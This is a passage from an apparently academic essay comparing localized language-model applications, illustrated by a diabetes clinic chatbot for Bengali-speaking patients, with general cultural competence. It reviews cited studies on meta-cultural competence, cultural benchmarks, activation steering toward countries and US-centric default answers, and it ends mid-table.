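Zhou and colleagues give two examples of what the field wants soon: a shopping agent that does not buy food forbidden by the user's religion, and an image generator that shows the local currency when it draws money. They also point out that developers adapted software for international use long before machine translation reached its recent quality. Many people would still deny that translation systems have general linguistic competence, but software firms did not have to wait for it, because translators only had to deal with the text in each program.

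The comparison is less helpful for a chatbot than for ordinary software. A translator can work from a complete list of a program's menus and error messages, but nobody can list every sentence a chatbot will write. The clinic could come closer to having such a list if a nurse wrote a set of standard answers and the chatbot only chose among them. The chatbot would then be easier to check but less able to handle unusual questions.

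Localization is easier in large part because people supply information that a general system would have to infer. To serve the whole world, the shopping agent would have to know the dietary laws of every religion and which of them each customer follows. It avoids this only if it serves a known community or if customers state their requirements, for instance by choosing "halal" on a settings page. The image generator similarly needs somebody to specify the country.

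A general assistant is the obvious counterexample to the first premise because it has no single application. People ask the same product about taxes, homework and condolence letters, so its developer can hardly narrow the audience. The best reply is that the premise concerns many aims, not all. The clinic can answer questions about breakfast without solving the general assistant's problem. This reply is sound, but it means localization can't replace competence as the goal for general assistants.

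Cultural competence may be very hard to achieve. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Anthis and colleagues as arguing that fair general-purpose language models are intractable in theory. However, that claim is about fairness, and an assistant might be culturally competent to a useful degree without being fair to everyone.

Dev and colleagues propose the main rival program, although they do not discuss Zhou and colleagues' argument by name. They object that existing tests address culture piecemeal, and they want one general framework that developers can adjust for each product. For example, a firm launching a model in a single country could give less weight to global diversity. To cover a new place, researchers would extend a shared store of cultural knowledge instead of building a new test.

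Such a framework could save the clinic some work by supplying questions about food, religious holidays and beliefs from the shared store. But none of the 13 topics is medicine, so staff would still have to write the half of their test where mistakes are more dangerous. Dev and colleagues call their list illustrative, and somebody could add medicine. They also say that their framework measures cultural intelligence but doesn't establish which cultural context a model should follow, or when. The clinic would have to decide this before it could set the weights, and those decisions are a large part of localization.

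Better general models would certainly help the clinic with Bengali and with food, but they would not make the first premise obsolete, because they would still lack local information such as who at the clinic may change a dose or which diet sheet the dietitian revised last month. *LKValues* (2026), a paper on Sri Lankan values, cites recent research that makes a similar point about non-Western settings. According to that research, success depends on language support, fit with institutions, safety, the task, the users and domain expertise, as well as the model's capability.

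### How narrow a narrow domain stays

The second premise fits the breakfast question well. To answer it, the chatbot needs to know about common Bengali dishes and their carbohydrates, but not about weddings or folk songs. The clinic also knows where to test the chatbot once it has named the application. *CuBEs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model's textbook understanding of cultural values can conflict with how it behaves in practice. Similarly, *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple tests of gender bias did not predict how models performed when they wrote English lessons or bedtime stories, and performance on one of these tasks did not predict performance on the other. If the same is true of cultural errors, the clinic will learn little from a model's score on a quiz about Bangladesh.

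In practice, though, health is not a narrow domain, because religion, family and money all affect the answer to a patient's question. A patient who asks about meals may be fasting for Ramadan, eating what a mother-in-law cooks for the whole household, or unable to afford the food on the diet sheet. *Invisible Users in Digital Health* (2026) reviews digital tools that promote physical activity among women from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds. It finds that the tools' technical features overlooked the women's cultural and relational contexts, and it recommends measuring activity in ways that fit the users' own ideas of health. The review doesn't cover diabetes care, but exercise is part of that care, and a step counter seems at least as narrow in scope as a chatbot about meals.

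The clinic can respond by adding fasting, family meals and cost to its list as separate topics, which increases the test from 300 questions to 3 × 5 × 50 = 750. This is more work, but still far less than the general test requires. Staff can also have the chatbot refer questions beyond a set boundary to a person, so that it does not have to advise on adjusting insulin during a fast.

A boundary only works if the chatbot can tell when a question crosses it. Suppose a patient writes, "What should I eat before dawn so that I last until evening?" The message doesn't mention Ramadan or medicine. A chatbot that treats the writer as a shift worker may suggest a filling breakfast and miss the danger of low blood sugar in someone who takes insulin and won't eat all day. The clinic therefore needs a chatbot with some knowledge of religion, if only to recognize when to involve the nurse.

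Staff also cannot list topics that they do not know matter. Oh and colleagues call these "unknown unknowns" and argue that researchers who study a culture from outside will overlook them. They point out that a task can depend on culture even when nobody labels it as cultural. In Korea, for example, work emails to superiors often begin with a remark about the season or the weather, which few tests of email writing would look for. Oh and colleagues share Zhou and colleagues' criticism of trivia tests, but their point about unknown unknowns is a reason not to fix the application's limits too early. They propose designing evaluations together with the people affected. The clinic could collect patients' questions for a month before it chooses its topics, and record the questions that the chatbot turns away.

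*'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) argues that the schemas used for other kinds of AI alignment do not easily capture culture, because culture also lies in context, subtext and personal experience. A longer list of topics would still miss some of this, so the clinic would also need to talk to patients about answers that were correct but felt wrong.

### What naming the audience achieves

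Zhou and colleagues would rather developers openly choose which varieties of a language to support than hide the choice behind a label such as "Spanish". The clinic made such a choice when it offered "Bengali". Many British Bangladeshi families come from the Sylhet region and speak Sylheti, which they rarely write, so answers in standard written Bengali may not suit them well. Because "Bengali" is on the clinic's list, a patient or receptionist can point out the problem, and staff can add spoken answers. With a general assistant, the variety of Bengali depends mostly on the model's training, and the clinic has no list to correct.

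Naming the audience also lets developers divide users by something they can act on. Zhou and colleagues give this as one reason for considering medical literacy instead of nationality. If clinic staff know that a patient doesn't know what a carbohydrate is, they can show photographs of plates with sensible portions, but knowing that the patient was born in Bangladesh doesn't help them decide what to change. Two of the clinic's three groups therefore share a language but differ in how much medical language they can follow.

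But a clearly stated choice can still be a bad one. The clinic could announce that its chatbot is for people who read English well, which would exclude many of the patients who struggle most with the leaflets. A choice that looks inclusive can also serve people badly. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compared how people and language models express emotions, warns that Spanish-language services for Latin American users may express emotion less appropriately than their English equivalents. A developer who names Latin American users as the audience and switches the system to Spanish might make it worse for them in this respect.

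Large categories also hide differences. *Common to Whom?* (2026) found that everyday cultural knowledge in India is regional, not national, and notes that practices may also vary within a region by religion, caste and gender. *TALES* (2025), a study of stories that language models wrote about India, found that cultural misrepresentation was worse in Indian languages with fewer digital resources and for people from lesser-known regions. An application could therefore name India as its audience and still fail a large part of that audience.

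The reply to this objection is that people can correct a stated choice more easily than a hidden one. That is true if the clinic publishes its list, the patients left out can find it, and somebody has to answer their complaints. Zhou and colleagues' argument doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, and who has the power to choose is a separate question. The first half of the premise, that naming an audience limits coverage, holds for the listed groups, but it doesn't help patients from unlisted groups. For them, the ability to estimate the preferences of people from an unfamiliar culture, which *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) discusses, would matter more.

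### Whether a role can settle when to adapt

A language technology can err by adapting too readily or by holding back too much, and Zhou and colleagues argue that which error is worse depends on the application. A recipe application may please its users by suggesting substitute ingredients from their own cuisine. A health application may do better to show cultural humility, because a wrong guess can stereotype or stigmatize patients.

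The diabetes chatbot has both roles, since it suggests meals, as a recipe application does, and answers questions about medicines. A single rule for the whole application would be either too cautious for meal suggestions or too permissive for questions about treatment, so staff have to set the role for each task. If a patient mentions a rice dish, the chatbot can suggest a smaller portion with more lentils. If a patient writes in Bengali about tablets, it should answer in Bengali and assume nothing about the patient's religion. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) supports setting the role by task. It describes teaching tasks that need different amounts and kinds of cultural fit, and concludes that changes to the model alone cannot provide that fit.

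Even a role fixed for each task may not suit every person. One Bengali-speaking patient may want advice about Ramadan without having to explain what it is. Another may be a Hindu from Kolkata, or a Muslim who can't fast for medical reasons and is tired of questions about it.

Zhong and colleagues tested how well language models represent individuals when given only general facts about them. For each of 1,000 anonymous respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, they gave seven models a profile that included age, education and occupation. They then compared the models' answers to 55 of the survey's questions with the respondent's own. They also tested the models with no information about the person, and with a simulated conversation about careers or investments that gradually revealed the person's circumstances.

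Profiles brought the answers of five of the seven models closer to people's real ones. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 80.8% of respondents, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of the respondent's group than the respondent's own answers were. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the model with another member of the group, the rate was about 50%. With conversations instead of profiles, GPT-5.1's rate fell to 32.4%.

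Some of this pull toward the average is hard to avoid. If only a stranger's age, education and job are known, the best guess is near the average for similar people, which is more typical than most of them are. The finding therefore reflects how little a profile reveals as well as how the models use it. After the conversations, GPT-5.1 stereotyped people less but did not predict their answers better. Its correlation with their real answers was 0.539 after conversations about careers and 0.574 after those about investments, both lower than with no information at all.

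However, the clinic doesn't need to predict its patients' values, since it can ask about the few things that affect treatment. The best defense of the fourth premise is that a role can include a procedure for asking. The chatbot might ask everyone who wants a meal plan, "Are there times when you don't eat, or foods you avoid?" A Muslim patient, a Hindu patient and a night-shift worker could each answer without explaining a religion. A fixed role can therefore settle how the system learns what to adapt to, but the adaptation still depends on the patient's answer and on how well the system uses it.

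### Does localization only move the problem?

A critic could accept all four premises and still object that localization requires the same kinds of judgment as cultural competence. Once the clinic has chosen its patients, the chatbot must still recognize the question about eating before dawn, address older patients politely and notice when a Bengali speaker is not a Muslim.

Research gives this objection some support. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 375 papers and identifies nine cultural capabilities that researchers try to measure or improve, including cultural knowledge, culturally suitable language and the avoidance of harm. A deployed system needs several of these at once, and the survey notes that improving one does not necessarily improve another. Yet 82% of the papers that propose ways to improve systems address only one capability, as do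 94% of those that propose ways to evaluate systems. The clinic's chatbot could give a correct answer about rice in a tone that offends the patient. Oh and colleagues quote a Korean user who had thought of ChatGPT as an assistant and felt a little offended when it began to reply in informal Korean.

The objection is correct about the kind of ability the system needs, but localization requires much less of it. The clinic's staff and patients can supply some of the judgment. A Bengali-speaking nurse can decide which form of "you" the chatbot should use, and staff can decide once that it will ask patients about fasting instead of guessing. The developer of a general system can't make such decisions in advance for every community. The chatbot must still make some judgments, such as recognizing the question about eating before dawn, but these are few enough for the clinic to test in many wordings.

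The saving shrinks as more clinics need chatbots. If 3,500 clinics each wrote 300 questions, they would write 1,050,000 in total, as many as the general test. But each clinic could launch its chatbot without waiting for the others, and people who know the patients would write the questions.

Whether localization works on a large scale therefore depends on how much one project can reuse from another. *Digital Harf* (2026) describes an Arabic speech therapy system whose designers planned for reuse. Under their plan, a team adapting the system to another language would keep the sequence of exercises, the scoring and the reports to caregivers. It would have to replace the words that children practice, the pictures, the wording of the prompts, the clinicians' examples and the guidelines on what is culturally appropriate. A plan is weaker evidence than a successful adaptation would be. A second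 diabetes clinic could probably reuse even more, including the rule about doses and many of the questions on medicines, but it would still have to learn who its own patients are.

### Upkeep and evidence of benefit

*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) describes cultural alignment as ongoing localization instead of a one-time correction, whereas the comparison so far has treated localization as a job that the clinic finishes. Drawing on more than 50 studies, the paper recommends having communities check the data, updating and rechecking it as norms change, and limiting claims to the settings that developers have tested.

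The clinic would have good reasons to follow this advice. Ramadan begins about 11 days earlier each year, and in England a fast in June lasts many hours longer than one in December, so fasting advice that was adequate one year may be poor a decade later. New patients also arrive, and the company that supplies the model may replace it. The 25-hour review would therefore need repeating, though most clinics could still manage it once a year. Without maintenance, the chatbot would gradually lose the close fit that justified building it.

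*TibetCPR* (2026) describes a system that teaches cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Tibet, with prompts in Tibetan, images of the highlands and a story about a snow lotus. Participants praised these features, and the Tibetan prompts seemed to make them less hesitant when practicing alone. But the researchers did not test a version without the local features, so they do not claim that localization improved learning. They regard localization as a way to fit a system to its users, which may affect whether people are willing to use it at all.

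The diabetes clinic could run the comparison the Tibetan study lacked. It could give half its patients the localized chatbot and the other half the same model with only the clinic's medical rules, then compare how often each group uses its version, how many answers a nurse has to correct, and how the patients' blood sugar changes. One clinic might have too few patients to detect a small effect on blood sugar, but it could learn within a few months whether patients use the localized version more.

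## The objection that no list of audiences is complete

A list of audiences does not help the people it leaves out. In *Meta-Cultural Competence*, Sougata Saha, Saurabh Kumar Pandey and Monojit Choudhury argue that even the longest list will leave some people out. They conclude that developers should aim for systems that can cope with cultures they have no data on.

They define a culture as any group that shares some combination of attributes, such as region, religion and age, and differs from other groups in some area of life. By this definition, dog lovers from Albuquerque are a culture. The distribution of these groups is long-tailed, meaning that a few are large and well documented, while a great many are small and rarely represented in training text.

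The number of groups grows quickly because each added attribute multiplies it. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined 58 identities from ten places in East and Southeast Asia with three age groups and two genders, which produced 348 personas. If it had also distinguished three degrees of religious observance, and urban from rural residents, it would have had 2,088.

Because the groups overlap, Saha and colleagues add, almost everyone belongs to at least one that is poorly documented. Suppose that a person belongs to 20 groups, and that each has a 10% chance of being poorly documented, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is poorly documented is then

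1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Missing knowledge matters only when a question requires it, so a system won't necessarily serve 88% of people badly. A dog lover from Albuquerque can probably get good tax advice from a system that knows nothing about the local dogs. Customs also change, so even the people on a list may eventually get outdated advice.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Saha and colleagues support their position with a thought experiment, the multi-pair octopus test. It extends one that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used in 2020 to argue that a system can't learn from text alone what words refer to.

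A storm strands two pairs of friends on two islands, with one member of each pair on each island. They find a telegraph and use it to chat, one pair at a time. Each pair has its own shared past, so the two conversations differ in subject and style. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It understands nothing about life on land, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns how the people on the second island tend to reply. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers the first island's messages itself without anyone noticing.

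Then another shipwreck strands a third pair, here called Ana and Ben. Ana lands on the first island, and her companions send a message asking whether Ben is on the second. The octopus has never seen a message between Ana and Ben. To avoid discovery, it must either convince Ana that Ben isn't there or write as Ben would. The islanders stand for people of different cultures, and the octopus stands for a system built on a language model. Saha and colleagues consider four strategies.

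| What the octopus does | Counterpart in a real system | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that Ben isn't there | The system refuses to serve people from unfamiliar cultures | Some groups get no service |
| Answers in the style of the friends it already knows | The system gives answers that fit well-documented cultures | Users get a worse service or have to adapt to the system |
| Reconnects the cable at fixed intervals to listen and learn | Developers periodically add new cultural data | New people don't arrive on schedule |
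| Notices that the conversation is unfamiliar, then reconnects the cable to learn | The system detects an unfamiliar culture and learns about it during use | None, since this is the strategy they recommend |

Saha and colleagues doubt that the octopus could choose to refuse, since it doesn't understand what is at stake on land. Answering from old patterns may work for a while, because Ana might decide that the shipwreck has affected Ben's mind. But as a fourth pair and then a fifth have the same trouble, the islanders will come to suspect the cable. Saha and colleagues class most current research as relearning on a schedule, including further training on cultural datasets and systems that look up cultural information before answering. They note that such systems still do poorly on cultures in the long tail.

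They recommend a strategy like that of a gambler with several slot machines, who must decide when to keep playing the best one so far and when to try another. The octopus has to recognize that its patterns no longer fit, keep the conversation going until it has reconnected the cable, and learn the new patterns from a few messages.

### Awareness of variation, explication and negotiation

When people have this ability, linguists call it meta-cultural competence. For a language system, it means noticing an unfamiliar culture, asking about it and learning from it during use. Saha and colleagues take its three parts from the linguist Farzad Sharifian.

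Suppose the diabetes clinic has a new patient, an Ethiopian Orthodox Christian, who writes in English that she is fasting and wants to know what to eat this week. On fasting days, many members of her church eat nothing until the afternoon and avoid meat, eggs and dairy all day. The clinic's staff were thinking only of Ramadan when they wrote the chatbot's instructions.

Awareness of variation means knowing that customs differ, even without knowing which ones this patient follows. A chatbot with this awareness might reply, "Fasting can mean eating nothing until evening, or giving up certain foods." Explication means stating one's assumptions and the limits of one's knowledge, as in "I've been assuming that you eat nothing in daylight, and I know little about other fasts." Negotiation means working out with the other person what they mean, for instance by asking, "Which foods do you leave out,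 and when is your first meal?" Cultural humility also calls for such questions.

According to Saha and colleagues, the underlying model has to acquire awareness of variation in training, while explication and negotiation belong to the whole system, including its interface. The clinic could therefore build explication and negotiation into its chatbot, but it would depend on the company that supplies the model for awareness of variation.

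### Measuring an ability that systems may not have

Saha and colleagues propose to measure awareness of variation through a model's uncertainty. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right. If a question about driving names no country, the model should be unsure of the answer, and it should become much surer once the question names Kenya. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

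where p is the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. With two possible answers, H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it considers both equally likely. The actual split between countries gives 0.92. The proposed score, Δ, is the average fall in entropy when the question names a country:

Δ = average over countries of [H(no country named) − H(country named)].

For example, a model might give "right" a probability of 70% when the question names no country, and give "left" 95% when it names Kenya. Entropy then falls from 0.88 to 0.29, so Kenya contributes about 0.6 to the average.

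As a demonstration, they put 25 questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, both without naming a country and with each of five countries named. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty for 48% of the questions about India and the United States, but for only 24% of those about Iran. The average change ranged from −0.29 for Iran to 0.09 for the United States. With so few questions and such varied results, only the figure for Iran is clearly different from zero.

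The score rises with the model's confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. If the model gave "right" a probability of 95% for Kenya, where people drive on the left, Kenya would add as much to the score as if the model had given "left" 95%. Saha and colleagues designed it this way to separate awareness from knowledge. But a visitor to Kenya would get a wrong answer without warning, which is the kind of failure that awareness should prevent. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide.

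For explication and negotiation, they suggest measuring how much input the system needs from the user, but they don't specify how to design such a test. Nejadgholi and colleagues offer their three levels as a complement to meta-cultural competence, which they regard as a long-term aim that doesn't determine what evaluators should measure now.

Researchers could still write a test before any system can pass it. They might invent a community with its own rules about fasting and gifts, so that no model's training data could describe it. Actors could play the members while researchers count how many questions each system asks before its advice fits the community. A good result would not guarantee success with a real community, whose members disagree about the rules, but a bad result would still be informative.

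### What a system can do by asking

The octopus can't ask Ana what she and Ben usually talk about, because it is impersonating Ben. An assistant can ask its users openly. The clinic's routine question about mealtimes and avoided foods would work for the Ethiopian patient too, even though nobody there had thought of her church. If the chatbot asked every patient, it wouldn't have to detect that her background is unfamiliar. That may be the hardest part of the recommended strategy, since she writes ordinary English and "fasting" is a common word.

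The thought experiment therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Saha and colleagues draw. A system must be able to learn from its users, but for a known task, a fixed question may be enough. A localized system can ask such a question too, probably more easily than a general system can, because its developers know which facts affect the advice. It can also refer an unusual case to a nurse, which is a form of refusal, but the patient still gets service.

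Fixed questions fail when nobody knows what to ask. A patient who stops taking her tablets during a religious retreat won't mention it when asked about food. In such cases, even a localized system would benefit from some awareness of variation, and Saha and colleagues expect meta-cultural competence to be useful in narrow-domain applications. They reject settling for cultural knowledge alone, which they consider practical in the short term but unable to scale. They don't discuss that approach in detail, and a localized system that asks questions is not an example of it.

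The octopus example also makes learning look easy. After reconnecting the cable, the octopus learns by listening while Ana talks to the real Ben. An assistant usually has no such conversation to listen to, so the user has to provide the information. Counting the user's inputs measures part of this effort but doesn't show which users have to make it. A system that asks only when something seems unfamiliar will put most of its questions to people from poorly documented groups, who then do more work for the same service.

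Asking everyone is fairer but takes more time overall. If 1,000 patients want meal plans and 50 of them have needs the clinic didn't foresee, the chatbot collects 1,000 answers to find those 50. At ten seconds per answer, that takes less than three hours of the patients' time in total, a reasonable amount when some of them take insulin. But a general assistant that asked everyone a similar question on every topic would soon become tiresome.

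### Whether models use the answers

Asking the user a question helps only if the system uses the reply. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 52 questions from health forums and 60 simulated patients from six cultures, including Afghan, Māori and Nepali. Each patient followed some of their culture's norms and rejected others, and 18 earlier conversations revealed which. A language model judge then checked each of the system's answers against a list of suitable accommodations.

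Without any information about the patient, GPT-5.2 accommodated 3.5% of the norms that patients followed. The rate rose to 6.5% with the earlier conversations and to 22.2% with an explicit list of the patient's norms. Listing the norms was much more effective than leaving the model to infer them, but most still went unaddressed. The low rates may partly reflect the scoring, since a good answer about a rash needn't mention how the patient's family makes decisions. The judge also agreed with two human annotators on only 64% and 62% of the answers they checked. The differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the rates themselves, because the same judge scored every condition.

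Models may fail at this even when they have identified the user's background. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models conversations with hints about the user's country, such as the name of a French shop, and then asked for a measurement or price from a picture. The best models from each family named the right country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two, but they were less reliable at choosing that country's units. Prompting them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap for the larger models. Developers can correct some of these failures with an instruction, at least for facts as fixed as units of measurement.

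### Tests of adaptation over several turns

*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,060 scenarios spanning 60 countries. In one, the tested model plays an employee who has to settle a work schedule, and another model plays a colleague. The colleague proposes working on April 27, King's Day in the Netherlands and a holiday for a Dutch teammate. The colleague then hints that the date may be a problem, and finally proposes overtime on the holiday, although the scenario describes people in the Netherlands as valuing leisure highly.

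GPT-4.1, the best of 14 models overall, detected the initial conflict in 69% of scenarios. It achieved its goal without causing a conflict in 58%, and in nearly all the rest it achieved the goal but caused one. GPT-4o showed knowledge of slightly more of the relevant customs than GPT-4.1 (61% against 58%) but detected only 45% of the conflicts. This supports Saha and colleagues' view that knowledge of customs is not enough.

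Some models also avoided a conflict without having learned the relevant custom. In one scenario, they ruled out chrysanthemums for a Dutch patient because people in China associate the flowers with death, apparently without having learned of a similar association in the Netherlands. The models may have been allowing for cultural variation in a basic way, or they may have applied a Chinese rule that happened to fit. Either way, the scenarios test whether models can apply documented customs, so they do not show whether models can learn new ones.

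In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) had five models choose among five replies in each of 48 conversations. The replies differed in style, for example from proud to humble, and the prompt named one of eight countries. Average accuracy was 64% for America and 49% for India. These scores are hard to interpret because any reply within a range based on three local annotators' choices counted as correct. In the researchers' example, the range includes three of the five replies, so random guessing would be correct 60% of the time. Each model also made only one choice per conversation, so it had no chance to adapt.

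A system that learns during use will make mistakes, so it also has to be able to repair them. For *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) generated 10,800 conversations in English, Chinese and Korean. In a third of them, someone breaks a social norm and then puts things right. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on some of these conversations and had it continue 100 others that involved norm violations. Human judges preferred its continuations 82% of the time over those of the same model trained on an older dataset. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the repairs, since the datasets differ in other ways too, and it doesn't test an unfamiliar culture.

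*Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the octopus's recommended strategy with a method that revises its estimate of the other speaker's culture after every turn. The estimate starts as a weighted mixture of country profiles, each of which scores six traits such as individualism, and the method then adjusts it to how the person is talking. On 450 social tasks, the method raised a small model's overall score from 3.56 to 3.80, though part of the gain may come from another component, which tracks what the speaker believes and wants. The pool of profiles is also fixed, so the method starts by describing a speaker from the long tail as a blend of listed countries.

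Tan and colleagues ran the closest test so far. A model plays a user and reveals the details of a problem over three to five stages. The assistant sees only the conversation, while a judge also sees the user's identity and a list of taboos and safety problems. In 14,610 conversations each, the 18 assistants avoided everything on the list 81% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did so 91% of the time. GPT-5 mini had the highest score for overall quality, 4.28 out of 5, but it also played the users and judged the conversations. In a separate check, its ratings were within one point of the human consensus 90% of the time.

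The scores don't show whether an assistant asked good questions, because users may volunteer the information it needs. In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father arranging a wedding tea ceremony at a hotel brings up the incense himself and points out that the assistant has missed the fire risk.

When Tan and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the hidden information, its quality score rose by only 0.13 points, and the share of conversations without a violation rose by 5.5 percentage points. So even full knowledge of the user would have added little in these scenarios. GPT-5 mini's scores also differed by no more than 0.165 points between identities, though they were lower for groups such as Tamil Hindus in Southeast Asia. If the long tail matters as much as Saha and colleagues think, one would expect larger gaps. But the model simulating a Tamil Hindu user may have as little information about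 Tamil Hindus as the assistant does, in which case both would miss the same mistakes. Testing this would require real users from those groups.

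## Whether language models use local knowledge without being told to

How much work localization takes depends partly on what a general model has already learned. Suppose the insurer's assistant in Madrid gives 911 as the emergency number. If the model gives 112 when the prompt mentions Spain, the insurer can fix the error with one line in the system prompt, and localization requires little beyond a general model. If the model never learned the Spanish number, the insurer has to supply it. General training may also make local answers less likely by teaching the model to give the same answers in every language. Work on one assistant for everybody would then make each local version harder to build.

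### The gap between implicit and explicit localization

Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much models depend on the question naming the country. They compiled nearly 12,000 two-choice items about names, cities, customs and everyday facts, in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. One option fits the United States, and the other fits a country where people speak the language. Each item has four versions, which differ in the language of the question and whether it names the country.

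| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | "In which city do I most likely live?" (Chicago or Istanbul) | "I live in Turkey", then the same question (explicit) |
| Question in Turkish | The same question in Turkish (implicit) | "I live in Turkey", then the question, all in Turkish (explicit) |

The explicit–implicit gap is a difference between two of these cells:

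gap = P(local answer | English question, country named) − P(local answer | local-language question, no country named).

If a model chooses Istanbul 90% of the time when an English prompt names Turkey, but 60% of the time when a Turkish prompt names no country, the gap is 30 percentage points.

The gap exceeded 10 points for most of the seven models and was smaller in larger models. It was 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 22 in the 27-billion version. For Meta's Llama 3.1, it was 37 points in the 8-billion version and 20 in the 70-billion version. The largest gap, 68 points, was for Bengali in Aya-8b, a model built specifically for many languages.

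The models' weaker Turkish or Bengali is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, though it could account for part of it, because the formula changes the language as well as the mention of the country. When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, in front of the local-language question, the gap shrank sharply in every model and language. The models' command of the language was evidently good enough to answer the questions once they had a hint.

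The language of the prompt alone did little to elicit local answers. On the items about Turkey, which were written in Turkish, Gemma 2 9B gave the local answer 56% of the time when the prompt didn't name the country, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When the prompt named the country, the model gave the local answer 91% of the time.

When the prompt did not mention a country, GPT-4o refused to choose an answer for 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. Refusing to guess where a user lives is sensible, and a culturally competent assistant might do the same, so a low rate of local answers is not always a fault.

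### Side effects of naming the country

These results support the view of localization as a thin layer, but the extra line in the prompt also changes answers that have nothing to do with the missing fact. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the models 24 open-ended tasks, including a bedtime story, an explanation of photosynthesis and a day in the life of an astronaut on Mars. They collected 30 answers to each, with and without the country named in the prompt, and measured how similar the answers were to one another. For Gemma 2 9B, naming the country raised average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368. For GPT-4o, similarity rose from 0.317 to 0.324, which is within the margin of error.

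The answers also became more stereotyped, according to GPT-4o's pairwise comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stereotype score rose from 0.003 to 0.222 for Gemma 2 9B's Turkish texts and from 0.008 to 0.403 for its English texts, where the prompt named the United States. No readers from the countries concerned checked these judgments.

Users would want some of this increase, since one of the tasks was a recipe for "a local dish". But part of it probably comes from local details in texts that didn't need them, such as an explanation of photosynthesis, which works the same way everywhere. Adding them there is a failure to recognize when adaptation is out of place. The insurer could reduce the problem with a narrower instruction, such as to use Spanish law, prices and telephone numbers, instead of a general statement that the customer lives in Spain.

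### Steering a model toward a place

A developer with access to a model's internals can also leave the prompt alone and change the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute for each token. Researchers call this activation steering. Veselovsky and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B as follows.

1. They ran many questions through the model twice, once with a line such as "I live in Turkey" and once without it.
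2. At a chosen layer, they saved the last token's list from every run.
3. They averaged the lists from the runs with the country, averaged those from the runs without it, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector.
4. When the model answered a new question that named no country, they added a multiple of this vector to the list at the same layer.

In symbols, v = mean(h with country) − mean(h without country), and the model continues from h + αv, where h is the list of numbers and α sets the strength. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 1) with the country and (1, 2) without it, then v = (2, −1). If a new question's list is (0, 2) and α = 2, the model continues from (4, 0).

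Steering the model with the vector raised the share of local answers, but less than naming the country in the prompt did. On the questions about cities, the share rose from 43% to 80% with the vector and to 100% with the country named. On questions from an existing cultural test, it rose from 75% to only 77% with the vector and to 86% with the country named. A vector computed from questions about names also worked on the other topics, so it seems to represent the place in general, not a list of Turkish names. When the researchers asked in English for a local recipe, the unsteered model gave one for a Tuscan bread soup, and the model steered toward the United States gave one for Texas chili.

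Steered texts were less uniform than those from prompts that named the country. GPT-4o also judged them less stereotyped in every language except French.

Veselovsky and colleagues then averaged the vectors of several countries to make a "universal" one, which pushes an answer toward whatever place the language of the question suggests. For Turkey, it raised the local share from 56% to 68%. The universal vector has the advantage that nobody has to specify the country, but it would make the answer worse for the Turkish speaker who rents a flat in Berlin, by pushing it further toward Turkish law. The other vectors work only if somebody has already chosen the country, a decision that localization requires anyway.

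Later work has found steering less dependable. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, tested it on countries that share a language, such as Egypt and Morocco, using Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. In Portuguese, a simple averaged vector raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 24% to 41% but cut the quality of open-ended answers from 5.5 to 2.6 out of 10. Their own method, which learns the vector from pairs of better and worse answers, reached 42% without that loss of quality. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) reports gains of at most 1.5 points from steering with language vectors, and losses in some configurations.

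The experiments with Gemma 2 2B also show that a small gap can be misleading. In Arabic, the unsteered model answered 21.7% of the questions correctly when they named the country and 21.0% when they didn't. Naming the country makes little difference if a model can answer few of the questions either way, so Bounhar and colleagues adjust the gap for overall accuracy.

### American answers to questions without a country

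Mor-Lan and colleagues studied what models do when only the language of a question indicates the place. Their benchmark, LocQA, has 44 questions, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", in 12 languages, with answers for 49 locales (2,156 answers in total). They asked 32 models the questions without giving instructions or answer options. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified which of the known answers each response contained, and it agreed with human checkers on 92% of a sample of 80.

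They could not simply count American answers, because an answer that is right for the United States may be right elsewhere too. Their measure of US bias subtracts this overlap:

US bias = share of responses that contain the US answer − share expected from overlap.

For each question, some proportion of the language's locales have the same answer as the United States. The expected share is the average of that proportion over all questions. For example, suppose the test has four questions in Spanish and covers only Spain and Mexico.

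| Question | US answer | Spain | Mexico | Expected overlap | Model's response | Contains US answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 911 | 112 | 911 | 0.5 | "911" | Yes |
| Drinking age | 21 | 18 | 18 | 0 | "18 in most countries, 21 in the US" | Yes |
| Currency | dollar | euro | peso | 0 | "The euro in Spain, the peso in Mexico" | No |
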